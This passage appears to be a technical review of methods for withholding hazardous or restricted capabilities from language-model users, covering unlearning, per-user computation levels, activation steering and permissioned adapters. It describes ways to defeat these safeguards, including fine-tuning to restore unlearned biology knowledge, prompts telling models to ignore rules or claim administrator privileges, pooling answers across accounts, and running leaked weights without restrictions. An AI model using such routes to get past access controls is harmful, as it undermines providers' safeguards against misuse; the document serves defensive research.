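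Distillation still requires a good teacher model. RMU left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the operations to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt, and distillation worked less well from the RMU version. Distillation passes on any damage to the abilities the teacher was meant to keep, along with any unwanted abilities that unlearning failed to suppress.

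Training a new network from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the suppressed model instead of starting afresh, then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(suppressed) + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the original is lost, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.5 give 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.29. At α = 0, nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1, the network is completely random.

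Damaging the model more made it more resistant but also meant that it needed more repair. For Korean, resistance increased roughly in line with computation, and an α of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires the developer to classify all of it.

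That saving is smaller for a provider with many profiles. Roland and colleagues' five profiles would take five training runs with filtering. With UNDO, the provider would train one full model and then spend 0.6 to 0.8 of a run on each profile, for a total of 4 to 5 runs, if the ratio from these small models holds at larger sizes. That total includes the unrestricted original, which would take a sixth run with filtering. Developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones could add unlearning before that step with little extra compute.

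The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with an α of 0.25 to Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP covers. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The team suspects that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of its pretraining data. A large developer could test this by distilling on more text.

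### How much fine-tuning newer methods withstand

Several groups have looked for resistance without the cost of distillation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes one approach as a contest between the developer and an imagined attacker. In simplified form, the developer solves

min over θ of max over δ of [*L*(forget, θ + δ) + λ*L*(retain, θ)],

where *L*(forget) is now low when the model has forgotten, and δ is the small change to the weights that would best restore the capability. The developer looks for weights that still forget after this change. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a cheap way to approximate the solution. According to the survey, NPO combined with SAM has matched TAR's resistance with far less computation.

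SAM prepares a model for small changes to its weights, but longer fine-tuning can change them much more. When Lee and colleagues extended their attack from 40 to 500 steps, models treated with SAM or with RepNoise, which adds noise to internal vectors, lost much of their resistance. UNDO resisted the longer attack better. Deeb and Roger also recovered the hidden facts from a RepNoise model after a wide enough search for good fine-tuning settings. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) focuses on the minor components of internal vectors, the directions along which they vary least, to make unlearning harder to reverse.

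The word "robust" can refer to very different tests. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has been told in the prompt to withhold a subject, here Harry Potter. Asking the prompted copy to ignore its instructions raised its score from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unrestricted model's 40.0. The same request raised the trained model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3, because its prompt contained no instruction to withhold the subject. This is useful against someone who can only query the model, but the test involves no fine-tuning. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which applies unlearning to toxic language, tests fine-tuning on either 10 examples from the forget set or 1,000 from the retain set. That is a sensible minimum, given what ten examples did to RMU, but a determined opponent could easily use more.

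For larger fine-tuning budgets, the best comparison comes from O'Brien and colleagues. In the earlier work they reviewed, fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid safeguards added after pretraining, and a few dozen steps were often enough. In their own tests on a model of 6.9 billion parameters, circuit breaking (another name for RR) quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The models trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Distillation after unlearning has matched filtered data only in much smaller models, and only against 500 steps.

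## Switching off part of the computation for each user

Rauba and colleagues keep one set of weights and run less of it for some requests than for others, whereas unlearning gives every user the same altered weights. In their design, a monitor collects signals about a request, such as its wording or the user's location. An allocator uses them to choose a privilege level, and an enforcer holds the model to that level while it runs. The provider can rewrite the allocator's rules without changing the weights. In the experiments, the monitor passed on only the prompt, so the privilege level depended on the question and not on who asked it.

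A filter checks the answers of a model running at full capacity. For a user at a low privilege level, the model instead skips some of its computation, and Rauba and colleagues argue that no amount of repeated prompting can bring that computation back. This is true of the computation itself, but a capability such as virology is out of reach only if it depends on the missing parts, and they concede that clever prompting or fine-tuning might still recover a capability.

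### Why a lower level shrinks what a layer can compute

The enforcer uses a technique from Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, who wanted one model that could run cheaply on easy questions. An ordinary layer multiplies its input vector *x* by a matrix *W*. The technique replaces *W* with a product *BA*. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the rows of *A*, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the columns of *B*, then

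*BA* = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + *b*₃*a*₃ + …

At level *g*, the enforcer uses only the first *g* rows of *A* and the first *g* columns of *B*, which leaves the first *g* terms of this sum:

*W*(*g*) = *B*(*g*)*A*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … (*g* terms).

The layer's output is therefore

*W*(*g*)*x* = (*a*₁·*x*)*b*₁ + (*a*₂·*x*)*b*₂ + … (*g* terms),

where each *a*·*x* is a single number. Whatever the input, the output is a mixture of the first *g* columns of *B*. Moving down a level takes one direction out of the mixture and adds none.

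For example, let *a*₁ and *b*₁ both be (1, 0), and let *a*₂ and *b*₂ both be (0, 1). Given the input (3, 1), the layer outputs (3, 1) at level 2 and (3, 0) at level 1. At level 1, the second number is zero for every input.

Each level can produce every output of the level below it only if the rows of *A* are independent. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ were both (1, 0), level 1 would output multiples of (1, 0) and level 2 would output multiples of (1, 1), so neither set would contain the other. Rauba and van der Schaar say dependent rows are extremely rare in practice.

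This argument covers one layer at a time. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running vector that also carries the results of other layers, so another layer may supply information that one layer is missing. Limiting a layer's possible outputs also does not always make the model's answers worse, because the missing direction may have been contributing to errors.

The product form can also increase computation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it takes as many multiplications as the original matrix at level 2,048, and twice as many at the full level of 4,096.

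### Training every level at once

A developer can apply this to an already trained model. Singular value decomposition, a standard algorithm, splits a matrix into this kind of sum, with the largest components first. Keeping all the components leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Rauba and colleagues tried simply dropping the smaller ones from two models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The models' predictions of ordinary text collapsed well before the lowest levels, because pretraining had prepared the weights to work only with every component present.

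The team therefore trained the models further. Each training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of text and pick a random level *g* below the maximum.
2. Run the batch at the maximum level and again at level *g*, and compute the loss for each.
3. Combine the two losses and update *A* and *B*.

The combined loss is

*e*^(−*s*)*L*(max) + *s* + *e*^(−*t*)*L*(*g*) + *t*,

where *s* and *t* are numbers that training also adjusts, with a separate one for each level. For a given loss *L*, the best *s* makes *e*^(−*s*) equal to 1/*L*. If the loss is 2 at the maximum level and 5 at a low level, the weights settle near 1/2 and 1/5, and the low level's larger loss does not dominate the updates. Running each batch twice can roughly double the cost of training.

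Every level uses the first few components, so training moves the most useful computation into them. In a model that Rauba and van der Schaar trained this way, the components ran from largest to smallest, with well under 1% of neighbouring pairs out of order, compared with about half in an ordinary model.

Rauba and colleagues then tested three simple tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance. As the level fell, models failed on the harder examples first. On a task of finding a pattern in a string, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 100% with all 896 components and 78% with 56. One allocator started every question at the lowest level and raised it while the model was uncertain. It reached 90% with an average of 178 components.

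That allocator reduces unnecessary computation but doesn't control access, because anyone who asks a hard question gets a higher level. To control access, a provider would have to cap each user's level. Even a low cap may not restrict much, because Llama-3.2-1B kept at least 96% of its full accuracy on all three tasks with 6% of its components.

### Suppressing chemistry and biology

Lowering a single level for the whole model weakens it in general, and there is no reason to expect a larger drop in chemistry than in history. Rauba and colleagues therefore gave each of the three feedforward matrices in every block its own level. (Feedforward matrices process each token by itself, while attention combines information from different tokens.) They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at many levels on about a billion tokens of general text, then lowered the level of one matrix at a time and measured the effect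 on exam subjects. Most reductions had very little effect, but a few hurt performance in particular subjects.

A search program then combined the useful cuts. It gave each combination a score:

score = (mean accuracy on kept subjects) − 2 × (mean accuracy on suppressed subjects) − penalties.

The penalty is 100 times any loss beyond one percentage point in a kept subject. Suppose the model scores 50% on the kept subjects and 40% on chemistry, for a score of 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3. A cut that lowers chemistry to 30% and changes nothing else raises the score to −0.1. A cut that lowers chemistry to 25% but also lowers one kept subject by three percentage points incurs a penalty of 100 × 0.02 = 2, so the search rejects it.

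The program found combinations that suppressed chemistry alone and others that suppressed chemistry and biology together. Rauba and colleagues report no degradation in the other subjects, and many combinations worked. RMU, the unlearning method, was less selective in virology and computer security. But Rauba and colleagues used a small model, and choosing the best of many combinations tends to exaggerate the effect.

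The team also checked whether a low level removes a capability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of saying whether some brackets balanced. At 512 components or more, the model's answers were useless, but a probe could still read the right answer from its final layer almost as often as the model normally gave it. At 64 or fewer, the probe's accuracy also fell nearly to chance. This is good evidence that running the whole network at a very low level removes the capability for one simple task. The experiment did not cover the chemistry cuts, which affected only a few matrices.

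### A profile for each principal

In September 2026, Vanagas and colleagues extended the method to several users and called it "capability-gated deployment". Their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 blocks with three feedforward matrices each, which gives 84 control points. Each point has ten levels, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible settings. A capability profile is a list of 84 levels, one for each point. When a request arrives, a gateway identifies the principal and the enforcer applies that principal's stored list.

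The developer trains the model once, then searches for a profile for each principal, including any added later. Because useful profiles lower only a few control points, the team lowered one to three random points independently, instead of the whole model, in half of the training steps. Training took 23 GPU-hours, and the full set of experiments on one model took about 45.

Testing all 10⁸⁴ settings is impossible, so the team first estimated the effect of each cut. One forward and backward pass through the model estimates how much each component contributes to the score for the right answer, and the predicted effect of a cut is minus the sum of the contributions it removes. If the last three components of a matrix contribute 0.2, −0.05 and 0.1, cutting the last two should lower the score by 0.05, and cutting all three should lower it by 0.25. These predictions had the right sign 92% of the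 time but underestimated the effect of large cuts. They added little to the search, since one using only measured effects chose the same chemistry profile with fewer tests.

### Combining restrictions and pooling answers

One profile is lower than another if none of its 84 levels is higher than the other's corresponding level. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, because each profile is lower than the other in at least one place. But any two profiles have a highest profile below both (their meet) and a lowest profile above both (their join), so the profiles form a lattice.

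Suppose there are three control points. The profile without biology is (4, 10, 10), and the profile without chemistry is (10, 10, 6). A user who should have neither subject gets the lower level at every point, (4, 10, 6). If two users each hold one of the profiles and share their answers, they can send each question to whichever account handles it better, so the provider has to consider the higher level at every point, (10, 10, 10), which is the full model.

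Vanagas and colleagues prove that such a group does at least as well in each field as its best member. A restriction that holds for each member may therefore fail for the group. If two accounts lack cybersecurity because of cuts in different places, their join may have no cuts at all. In the experiments, three of the four joins were the full model, because the profiles cut different control points. To guarantee that the group also lacks cybersecurity, the provider must test the join, and will probably have to give both accounts some of the same cuts. This standard is cautious, because neither account runs the join, and sharing text may not reproduce everything the join could compute.

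Adding restrictions is safer. If lowering a level never raised accuracy in a restricted field, the meet, which is below both profiles, could be no more accurate there than the less accurate of the two, and a field that one profile suppresses would stay suppressed. This condition does not always hold. Cutting control points one at a time raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. On held-out questions, however, no meet regained more than 2.4 points compared with the profiles it came from, and none of these gains was statistically significant.

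The kept abilities have no such protection. A question's margin is the right answer's score minus the score of the best wrong answer. Suppose a question has a margin of 1.0, and each of two profiles lowers it by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under either profile alone, with a margin of 0.4, but answers wrong under both, because the margin falls to 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. If every question were like this one, two profiles that each had no collateral alone would together make the model answer every question wrong. So no formula can bound the collateral of a combination using only the collateral of its parts.

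This happened in the real models, too. Of 92 questions that Qwen answered correctly under both the biology profile and the chemistry profile, it missed 3 under their meet. The effect was much larger in a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Each of its three profiles alone changed accuracy on distant subjects, such as philosophy and US history, by at most 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A provider therefore has to test every combination it plans to serve.

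### What the profiles removed

The table shows how much each Qwen profile lowered accuracy on held-out questions, in percentage points. The full model scored 40.1 points above guessing in biology, 22.8 in chemistry and 16.6 in cybersecurity. The related subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science. The last column gives perplexity (a measure of error in predicting ordinary text) relative to the full model.

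| Profile | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Hazardous cybersecurity | Related subjects | Distant subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09× |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10× |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12× |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18× |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37× |

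These restrictions are too weak to deny anyone a capability. Under the biology profile, accuracy on hazardous biology fell only from about 65% to 61%. The profiles also were not selective. The biology profile lowered accuracy more in chemistry than in biology, and the cybersecurity profile lowered accuracy in both fields while slightly raising it in cybersecurity. There were only about 200 held-out chemistry questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

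Other searches for single-field profiles did somewhat better. On held-out questions, the profiles they found lowered Qwen's accuracy by 8.0 points in biology (20% of its lead over guessing) and 6.9 points in chemistry (31%). On SmolLM2, however, the chemistry profile raised chemistry accuracy by 4.1 points.

The limit on damage to ordinary text explains part of the weakness. Vanagas and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by at most 10%, and no cybersecurity profile met that limit. Combinations of separately chosen profiles always exceeded the limit too, although a search for one profile covering several fields could stay within it. A provider may therefore need a new search for each combination, which is much less convenient than taking the lower level everywhere.

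To find out why cybersecurity was so resistant, the team tested every control point at each of its nine lower levels, for 756 cuts in all. Within the perplexity limit, strong cuts reduced the margin on cybersecurity questions only 36% as much as the average for biology and chemistry. But the model had answered fewer cybersecurity questions correctly before any cuts, which left fewer correct answers to spoil. On matched sets of 87 questions that the model had answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as easy to suppress as biology, and chemistry was unusually easy.

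### Removal or masking

Vanagas and colleagues conclude that their profiles remove capabilities rather than mask them at settings a provider could use. They base this on the masking gap, which compares the fall in the model's accuracy with the fall in a probe's accuracy. On held-out questions, the profiles' gap as a percentage of a deliberately built filter's gap was 13% for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity.

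This is poor evidence because the profiles are so weak. Suppose the biology profile only masked knowledge, lowering the model's accuracy by 3.8 points and the probe's by none. A filter that masked knowledge and lowered the model's accuracy to chance would have a gap of about 40 points, so the profile's gap would be about 9% of the filter's (3.8/40.1). The measured 13% is no lower than that, so it is not evidence that the profile removed knowledge rather than masking it. For chemistry, pure masking would give about 23%, well above the measured 7%, but the chemistry probe was too weak to support a firm conclusion. The cybersecurity profile suppressed nothing on held-out questions, so there was no masking to measure.

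Another of the team's tests suggests that the knowledge survived. They trained a probe on each block of the model. A cut that removed the knowledge should have lowered the probe's accuracy at that block, but the team could still read the knowledge with the probes after every cut, through the final layer. This agrees with the model's own answers, which were still right on about 61% of the biology questions. A profile may have removed the information behind a few answers, but it did not remove the model's knowledge of biology as a whole.

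The team's method for detecting masking from answers alone failed on held-out questions. It relied on masked accuracy returning when the team combined a profile with others, but combining profiles lowered accuracy further on average for every profile. The strong correlation on the search half arose because the team had chosen profiles and fitted probes on that same half.

### Steering internal vectors by permission

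Two other methods run the whole model for everyone but shift its internal vectors according to the user's permission. Both are designed for companies whose departments are allowed to see different information.

The first is AAAC, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe. It needs no training. The developer runs sample questions for each department and averages the resulting vectors at a few layers, which gives each department an anchor. When a user asks something, the software measures how far the model's vectors are from that user's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software adds

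α(*c* − *h*) − β × [sum of (*c*′ − *h*) over the forbidden departments]

to the vector *h*, where *c* is the user's own anchor and each *c*′ is the anchor of a department the user may not access.

The team set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. Suppose *h* is (2, 2), the user's anchor is (4, 2) and the only forbidden anchor is (0, 2). The first term adds (1.2, 0) and the second adds (0.04, 0), so *h* moves to (3.24, 2). Nearly all the movement comes from attraction to the permitted anchor.

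Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on invented questions for five departments, and another model judged the answers. The violation rate, based on restricted terms in the output, was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the system prompt only stated the rules. When users pretended to have another role, 8% to 10% of attempts succeeded, compared with 28% to 31% with the prompt alone. An average of fluency and agreement with the permitted answer rose slightly on all three models, to between 0.61 and 0.68 out of 1. But on Gemma, a score for how well answers met permitted requests fell from 0.81 to 0.75. Answers took 10% to 25% longer than with no access rules. The method handles each question separately, so it does not track what a user gathers over a long conversation.

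Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, leave the model's own weights frozen but train a small module for each permission. They found that changing a user's permission in the prompt moved the model's vectors mainly along a few directions. A matrix *R* picks out 32 of these directions from the thousands available, giving a short vector *z* = *Rh*. The module for the user's permission turns *z* into *z*′ = *Wz* + *b*, and the software changes *h* to

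*h* + α*R*ᵀ(*z*′ − *z*).

Everything outside the 32 directions stays the same. For example, if *h* is (3, 1) and *R* picks out only the first coordinate, then *z* is 3. If the module changes *z* to 1 and α is 0.5, *h* becomes (2, 1).

The test used medical and administrative records with four levels of permission. The lowest allowed the model to reveal only that a patient had a health-related visit, and the highest allowed it to give the patient's name and address. F1 here measures how accurately and completely the answers gave the permitted details.

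| Model | Method | Answers that leaked restricted details | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No access rules | 96.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Permit | 0.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No access rules | 97.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rules in the prompt | 42.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Permit | 2.5% | 80.4% |

When prompts told the Llama model to ignore its rules or claimed administrator privileges, Permit leaked in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% when the rules were written in the prompt. Training took about two hours on one GPU and increased the number of parameters by less than 0.002%. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend Permit as an addition to existing access controls.

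In this test, the restricted details were in the record the model was reading, not in the model's weights. Ordinary software could have deleted a labelled field, such as an ID number, before the record reached the model. Permit is more useful for free text, where permitted and forbidden details are mixed together. Neither this test nor the one for AAAC shows that steering can withhold a skill the model learned in pretraining, such as virology. The model still uses all of its parameters, so any capability that steering hides remains in the computation.

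### Changes to the weights

All these methods depend on the provider's software applying the right setting to each request. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), a related design that switches whole modules on and off, treats a missing permission as a refusal and keeps each request's cached results separate. Separating cached results matters for these methods too, because results the model computed at a high privilege level could otherwise carry over into a restricted user's answer.

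Vanagas and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles do not withstand changes to the weights. El Feghali and colleagues object that varying the number of components offers no protection once someone releases the weights, because the file contains every component and anyone who has it can set all the levels to the maximum. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model could also weaken a profile unintentionally, because training may move useful computation into components that the profile leaves on. The provider would have to retest the profile after each customer's training and perhaps search for a new one.

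## Separate adapters and expert modules for each domain

Lowering levels and steering vectors both restrict knowledge that a network has already spread through shared parameters. A developer can instead train each restricted domain into weights of its own. The developer freezes a base model and trains one adapter per domain, and the provider loads only the adapters that a user may have. For a matrix *W* in the base model and an input *x*, the output is

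*Wx* + *B*₁*A*₁*x* + *B*₂*A*₂*x* + …,

with one *BAx* term for each loaded adapter. If the provider leaves out the virology adapter, its term is missing, and no prompt can bring it back.

### How AdapterSwap handles a request

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, imagine a hospital where a cardiologist and a member of the finance office both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist may use adapters trained on appointment notes and patient records, so the answer reflects what patients paid. The finance office may use adapters trained on payroll and supply spending, so its answer reflects the hospital's costs. Each request goes through four steps:

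1. The software looks up the user's access categories.
2. A small separate model turns the question into a vector.
3. A statistical model ranks the adapters by how closely the question resembles text from each adapter's domain.
4. The software rules out the adapters that the user may not have and loads the best remaining one onto the base model, which writes the answer.

To test this, the team trained adapters on pages from 21 websites and treated each website as a separate access category. The models read the first half of a page and predicted the second half. The table gives their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between. For the last column, the team retrained the website's adapter after deleting the test pages from its training data.

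| Base model | With access | Without access | Website's adapter, retrained without the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

The restriction clearly worked for these pages. But the last column suggests that the adapters had mostly memorised particular pages. With Llama-2, training on other pages from the same website lowered perplexity only from 15.2 to 11.9. The results are good evidence that a provider can withhold records this way, but weaker evidence that it can withhold a general skill such as virology. Some of the rise in perplexity without access may also come from loading an unsuitable adapter, since the software always loaded the best permitted one and never ran the base model alone.

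Separate adapters also make data easier to delete. If the hospital has to delete a patient's file, it retrains only one adapter, which took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection. *AC-LoRA* describes a similar system for company chatbots, which also picks adapters by permission and similarity to the question.

### Users with several domains

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines a security domain as a set of records that all require the same credentials. The provider's software authenticates the user and attaches to each query a list of permitted domains that the user cannot change. If the list contains one domain, the software loads that domain's adapter. The team tried three ways to serve a user with several permitted domains.

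"Activate" runs all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs. It needs no further training, but its performance fell sharply beyond two domains. "Merge" combines the adapters into one in advance, for each combination of domains that some user can access. Its performance fell more slowly as the number of domains grew. "Union" trains a new adapter on the pooled data for each combination. It performed best and still performed well beyond four domains, but it required the most training.

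Fleshman and colleagues had the same trouble with mixing adapters. When they loaded the two best-ranked adapters instead of one, Llama-2's perplexity rose from 2.4 to 19.5, which is worse than having no access. Gemma's rose from 3.1 to 588.

Part of the damage comes from averaging, which applies each of five adapters at a fifth of its strength. Adapters can also cancel each other out, even when their updates are perpendicular. Suppose one adapter adds 2*x*₁ to one of a layer's outputs and another subtracts 2*x*₂ from the same output, so that their updates are (2, 0) and (0, −2). On the input (1, 1), the first adds 2 and the second subtracts 2, which leaves the output unchanged.

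Researchers disagree about how much the geometry of the updates matters. *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* (2026) attributes the poor results of ordinary merging to adapters working in misaligned sets of directions, and favours merging methods designed for low-rank adapters. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) compared plain averaging with a method that averages the directions of the updates separately from their sizes. Separating the two brought no consistent benefit, and the angles between updates predicted little about performance. They suspect that the adapters interfere later, in shared nonlinear processing. Their evidence is weak because the merged models answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the factual questions correctly, which leaves little room for one method to beat another.

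### Checking that the right adapter ran

Jayaraman and colleagues also propose an audit in which the auditor sends the same question as two users who share no domains and compares the results. One measure, the utility gap, is how much better the model answers a domain's questions for a user who has that domain than for one who does not. On a Llama model, with two domains per user, the gap in exact-match accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 59 percentage points for Union, 20 for Activate and 18 for Merge.

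The other measure, the domain distinguishability index, scores how well an auditor can use signals such as the model's loss to tell which of the adapters' training text belongs to the active domain. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. With one active domain, scores were mostly above 0.9. On a set of medical questions that the team divided into ten artificial domains, the utility gap was close to zero, but the strongest test still identified the active domain almost perfectly.

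These measures can reveal a software error that loads the wrong adapter, but they cannot establish that an unauthorised user learns nothing. A utility gap of 50 points could mean 50% accuracy for authorised users and 0% for excluded users, or 90% and 40%, and in the second case excluded users still get many correct answers. The index measures how recognisable a domain's training text is, which is weak evidence of what someone could do with the answers.

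Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues scored about 0.65 on the index and took this as a sign of weak privacy because it was above chance, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues count a high score as good separation. Each reading makes sense for a different question. A recognisable trace of a running adapter may reveal something about its training data to the people allowed to use it, but it is not evidence of a leak from an adapter that the provider left out.

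### Experts trained by separate data owners

Adapters are small, but the same approach works with much larger modules. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains several feedforward networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DEMix, a design from 2021, assigned one expert to each domain so that developers could add or remove domains after training. However, the shared attention layers were still trained on data from every domain, so removing an expert did not remove what those layers had learned from its domain's data.

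In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) close this route by freezing the shared layers. They trained a public model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then copies the public model's feedforward networks and trains the copy as a new expert on private data, alongside the frozen original. The owners never share their data or train together. Because the new experts all train alongside the same public expert, they learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another.

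The router gives each expert a score, *r*·*x*, where *x* is the token's vector and *r* is a vector learned for that expert. It runs the highest-scoring experts and mixes their outputs, weighting each in proportion to *e* raised to its score. If the public expert scores 2 and the news expert scores 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. To exclude the news data, the provider deletes the news expert and its *r*, which requires no further training. The public expert then gets a weight of 1.

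The team simulated seven private collections, including news, code and mathematics. The full model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert lowered performance on news writing and had little effect on unrelated tasks. Keeping the data separate did little harm to performance. In a smaller version with three private collections, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a mixture of experts trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5 with about twice FlexOlmo's computation and 46.3 with the same amount.

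### What an unloaded module guarantees

If the provider does not load an adapter for a user, the model cannot leak to that user what only that adapter learned. More precisely, if the base model, the permitted adapters and the software that chooses among them were all built without the restricted data, then replacing that data with any other text would leave every answer to that user unchanged, or equally probable if the model samples its answers. This holds however the user words the request and however many times they try, and even if they have the base model's weights, as long as the restricted adapter is not in the file. Training a model to refuse gives no comparable guarantee. On questions adapted from an existing dataset, the models that Almheiri and colleagues trained to answer or refuse by role still granted 24% to 34% of unauthorised requests.

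AdapterSwap ranks a user's permitted adapters with a model fitted on sample text from every domain, including restricted ones. The restricted text could therefore slightly influence which adapter the user gets, although this would leak very little information.

The guarantee does not cover knowledge already in the base model. Jayaraman and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's questions. But in Che and colleagues' tests, the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 70% on hazardous biology without any such adapter. Leaving out a biology adapter would therefore withhold only what the adapter added. Jayaraman and colleagues formally define access control as correct if the model uses only parameters from permitted domains and parameters that belong to no domain. A model could meet this definition and still answer a dangerous question using its base parameters.

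How much ability can be withheld in FlexOlmo depends on what the public base model can already do. On mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. On writing news, the public model already scored 76.0 and the full model 80.7, even though the team had removed news articles from the public data.

Users may also get a restricted ability from a domain they are allowed to use. Shi and colleagues continued training the public model on one collection at a time. Training on code raised its coding score from 1.1 to 21.0, but training on mathematics raised it to 15.8. A provider that withheld the code expert but allowed the mathematics expert might therefore still give users most of the ability to code.

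Sun and colleagues also point out that controlling access to information does not control how a model uses it once it is in the prompt. If a search tool puts a confidential record in the prompt, the model can repeat it no matter which adapters are loaded.

Finally, the guarantee fails if the adapter files leak. Anyone who has the base model and a restricted adapter can load them together without an account check. Some of the adapter's training text may also be recoverable from the file. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and tried ten times to get each continuation. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on that collection, 0.7% from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 0.1% from a model not trained on the collection. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any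 one example can affect the weights.

Zhang and colleagues argue that dividing parameters by permission is impractical, because it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge from general abilities without damaging the model. This objection is strong against dividing a finished model, but weaker against an adapter that teaches new facts, such as a hospital's records, because the base model never contained them. Virology falls in between, because the developer would have to filter it out of the base model's pretraining data and then teach the whole field to an adapter.

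### Adapters that refuse

Locket instead starts with a base model that has every feature, and the provider trains adapters that make it refuse to use particular features, such as mathematics or coding. For each customer, the provider merges in the adapters for the features that the customer has not unlocked.

Locket's refusal adapters can restrict an ability that the base model already has, which ordinary domain adapters can't do. But if the software fails to load a refusal adapter, an unauthorised user gains access, whereas a missing domain adapter only denies access to an authorised user. Locket also suppresses the capability without removing it, so someone with the weights can run the model without the refusal adapters. Interference between adapters becomes a security problem too, because a poor merge could weaken a refusal or spread it to features that the customer has paid for.

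### Capacity and the cost of many roles

An adapter has far fewer parameters than its base model, which limits how much it can learn. Fleshman and colleagues found that adapters trained on smaller collections tended to predict their text better, probably because they had more parameters for each token of training data. When the team kept retraining one adapter on a growing archive of news, its performance on the first month's news declined. Splitting a domain across several adapters reduces this problem, but the software then has to find the right one, which it did for 69% to 81% of pages in the test with 21 websites. These experiments tested memory for documents, so they don't show whether an adapter could store knowledge of a whole scientific field. Developers can avoid the limit by training larger modules during pretraining.

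Serving costs depend mainly on how the provider handles combinations of domains. All users can share one copy of the base model, and ten domains need only ten adapters if the software combines them when a request arrives. Merge and Union may need a separate adapter for every combination, which means up to 1,023 for ten domains. If each adapter were 1% of the base model's size, ten would add 10% to the storage needed, while 1,023 would take up about ten times as much space as the model. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations, but they acknowledge that their methods do not scale well beyond a handful of domains and do not support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps.

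Union also lacks the easy deletion that makes AdapterSwap attractive. With ten domains, each domain belongs to 512 of the possible combinations, so deleting a single patient's file could mean retraining 512 adapters instead of one.

Full experts need more storage and computation than adapters. FlexOlmo's seven private experts bring the model from 7 billion parameters to 37 billion, adding about 4.3 billion each. Only four experts run for each token, but that still means 20 billion active parameters. Even a version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary model of 7 billion parameters.

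## Confining a capability to removable modules during pretraining

In gradient routing, the developer trains one model on all the text but directs much of what it learns from virology papers into reserved parameters, which the provider can later switch off. The developer therefore doesn't have to filter virology out of a base model and then teach the whole field to a small adapter.

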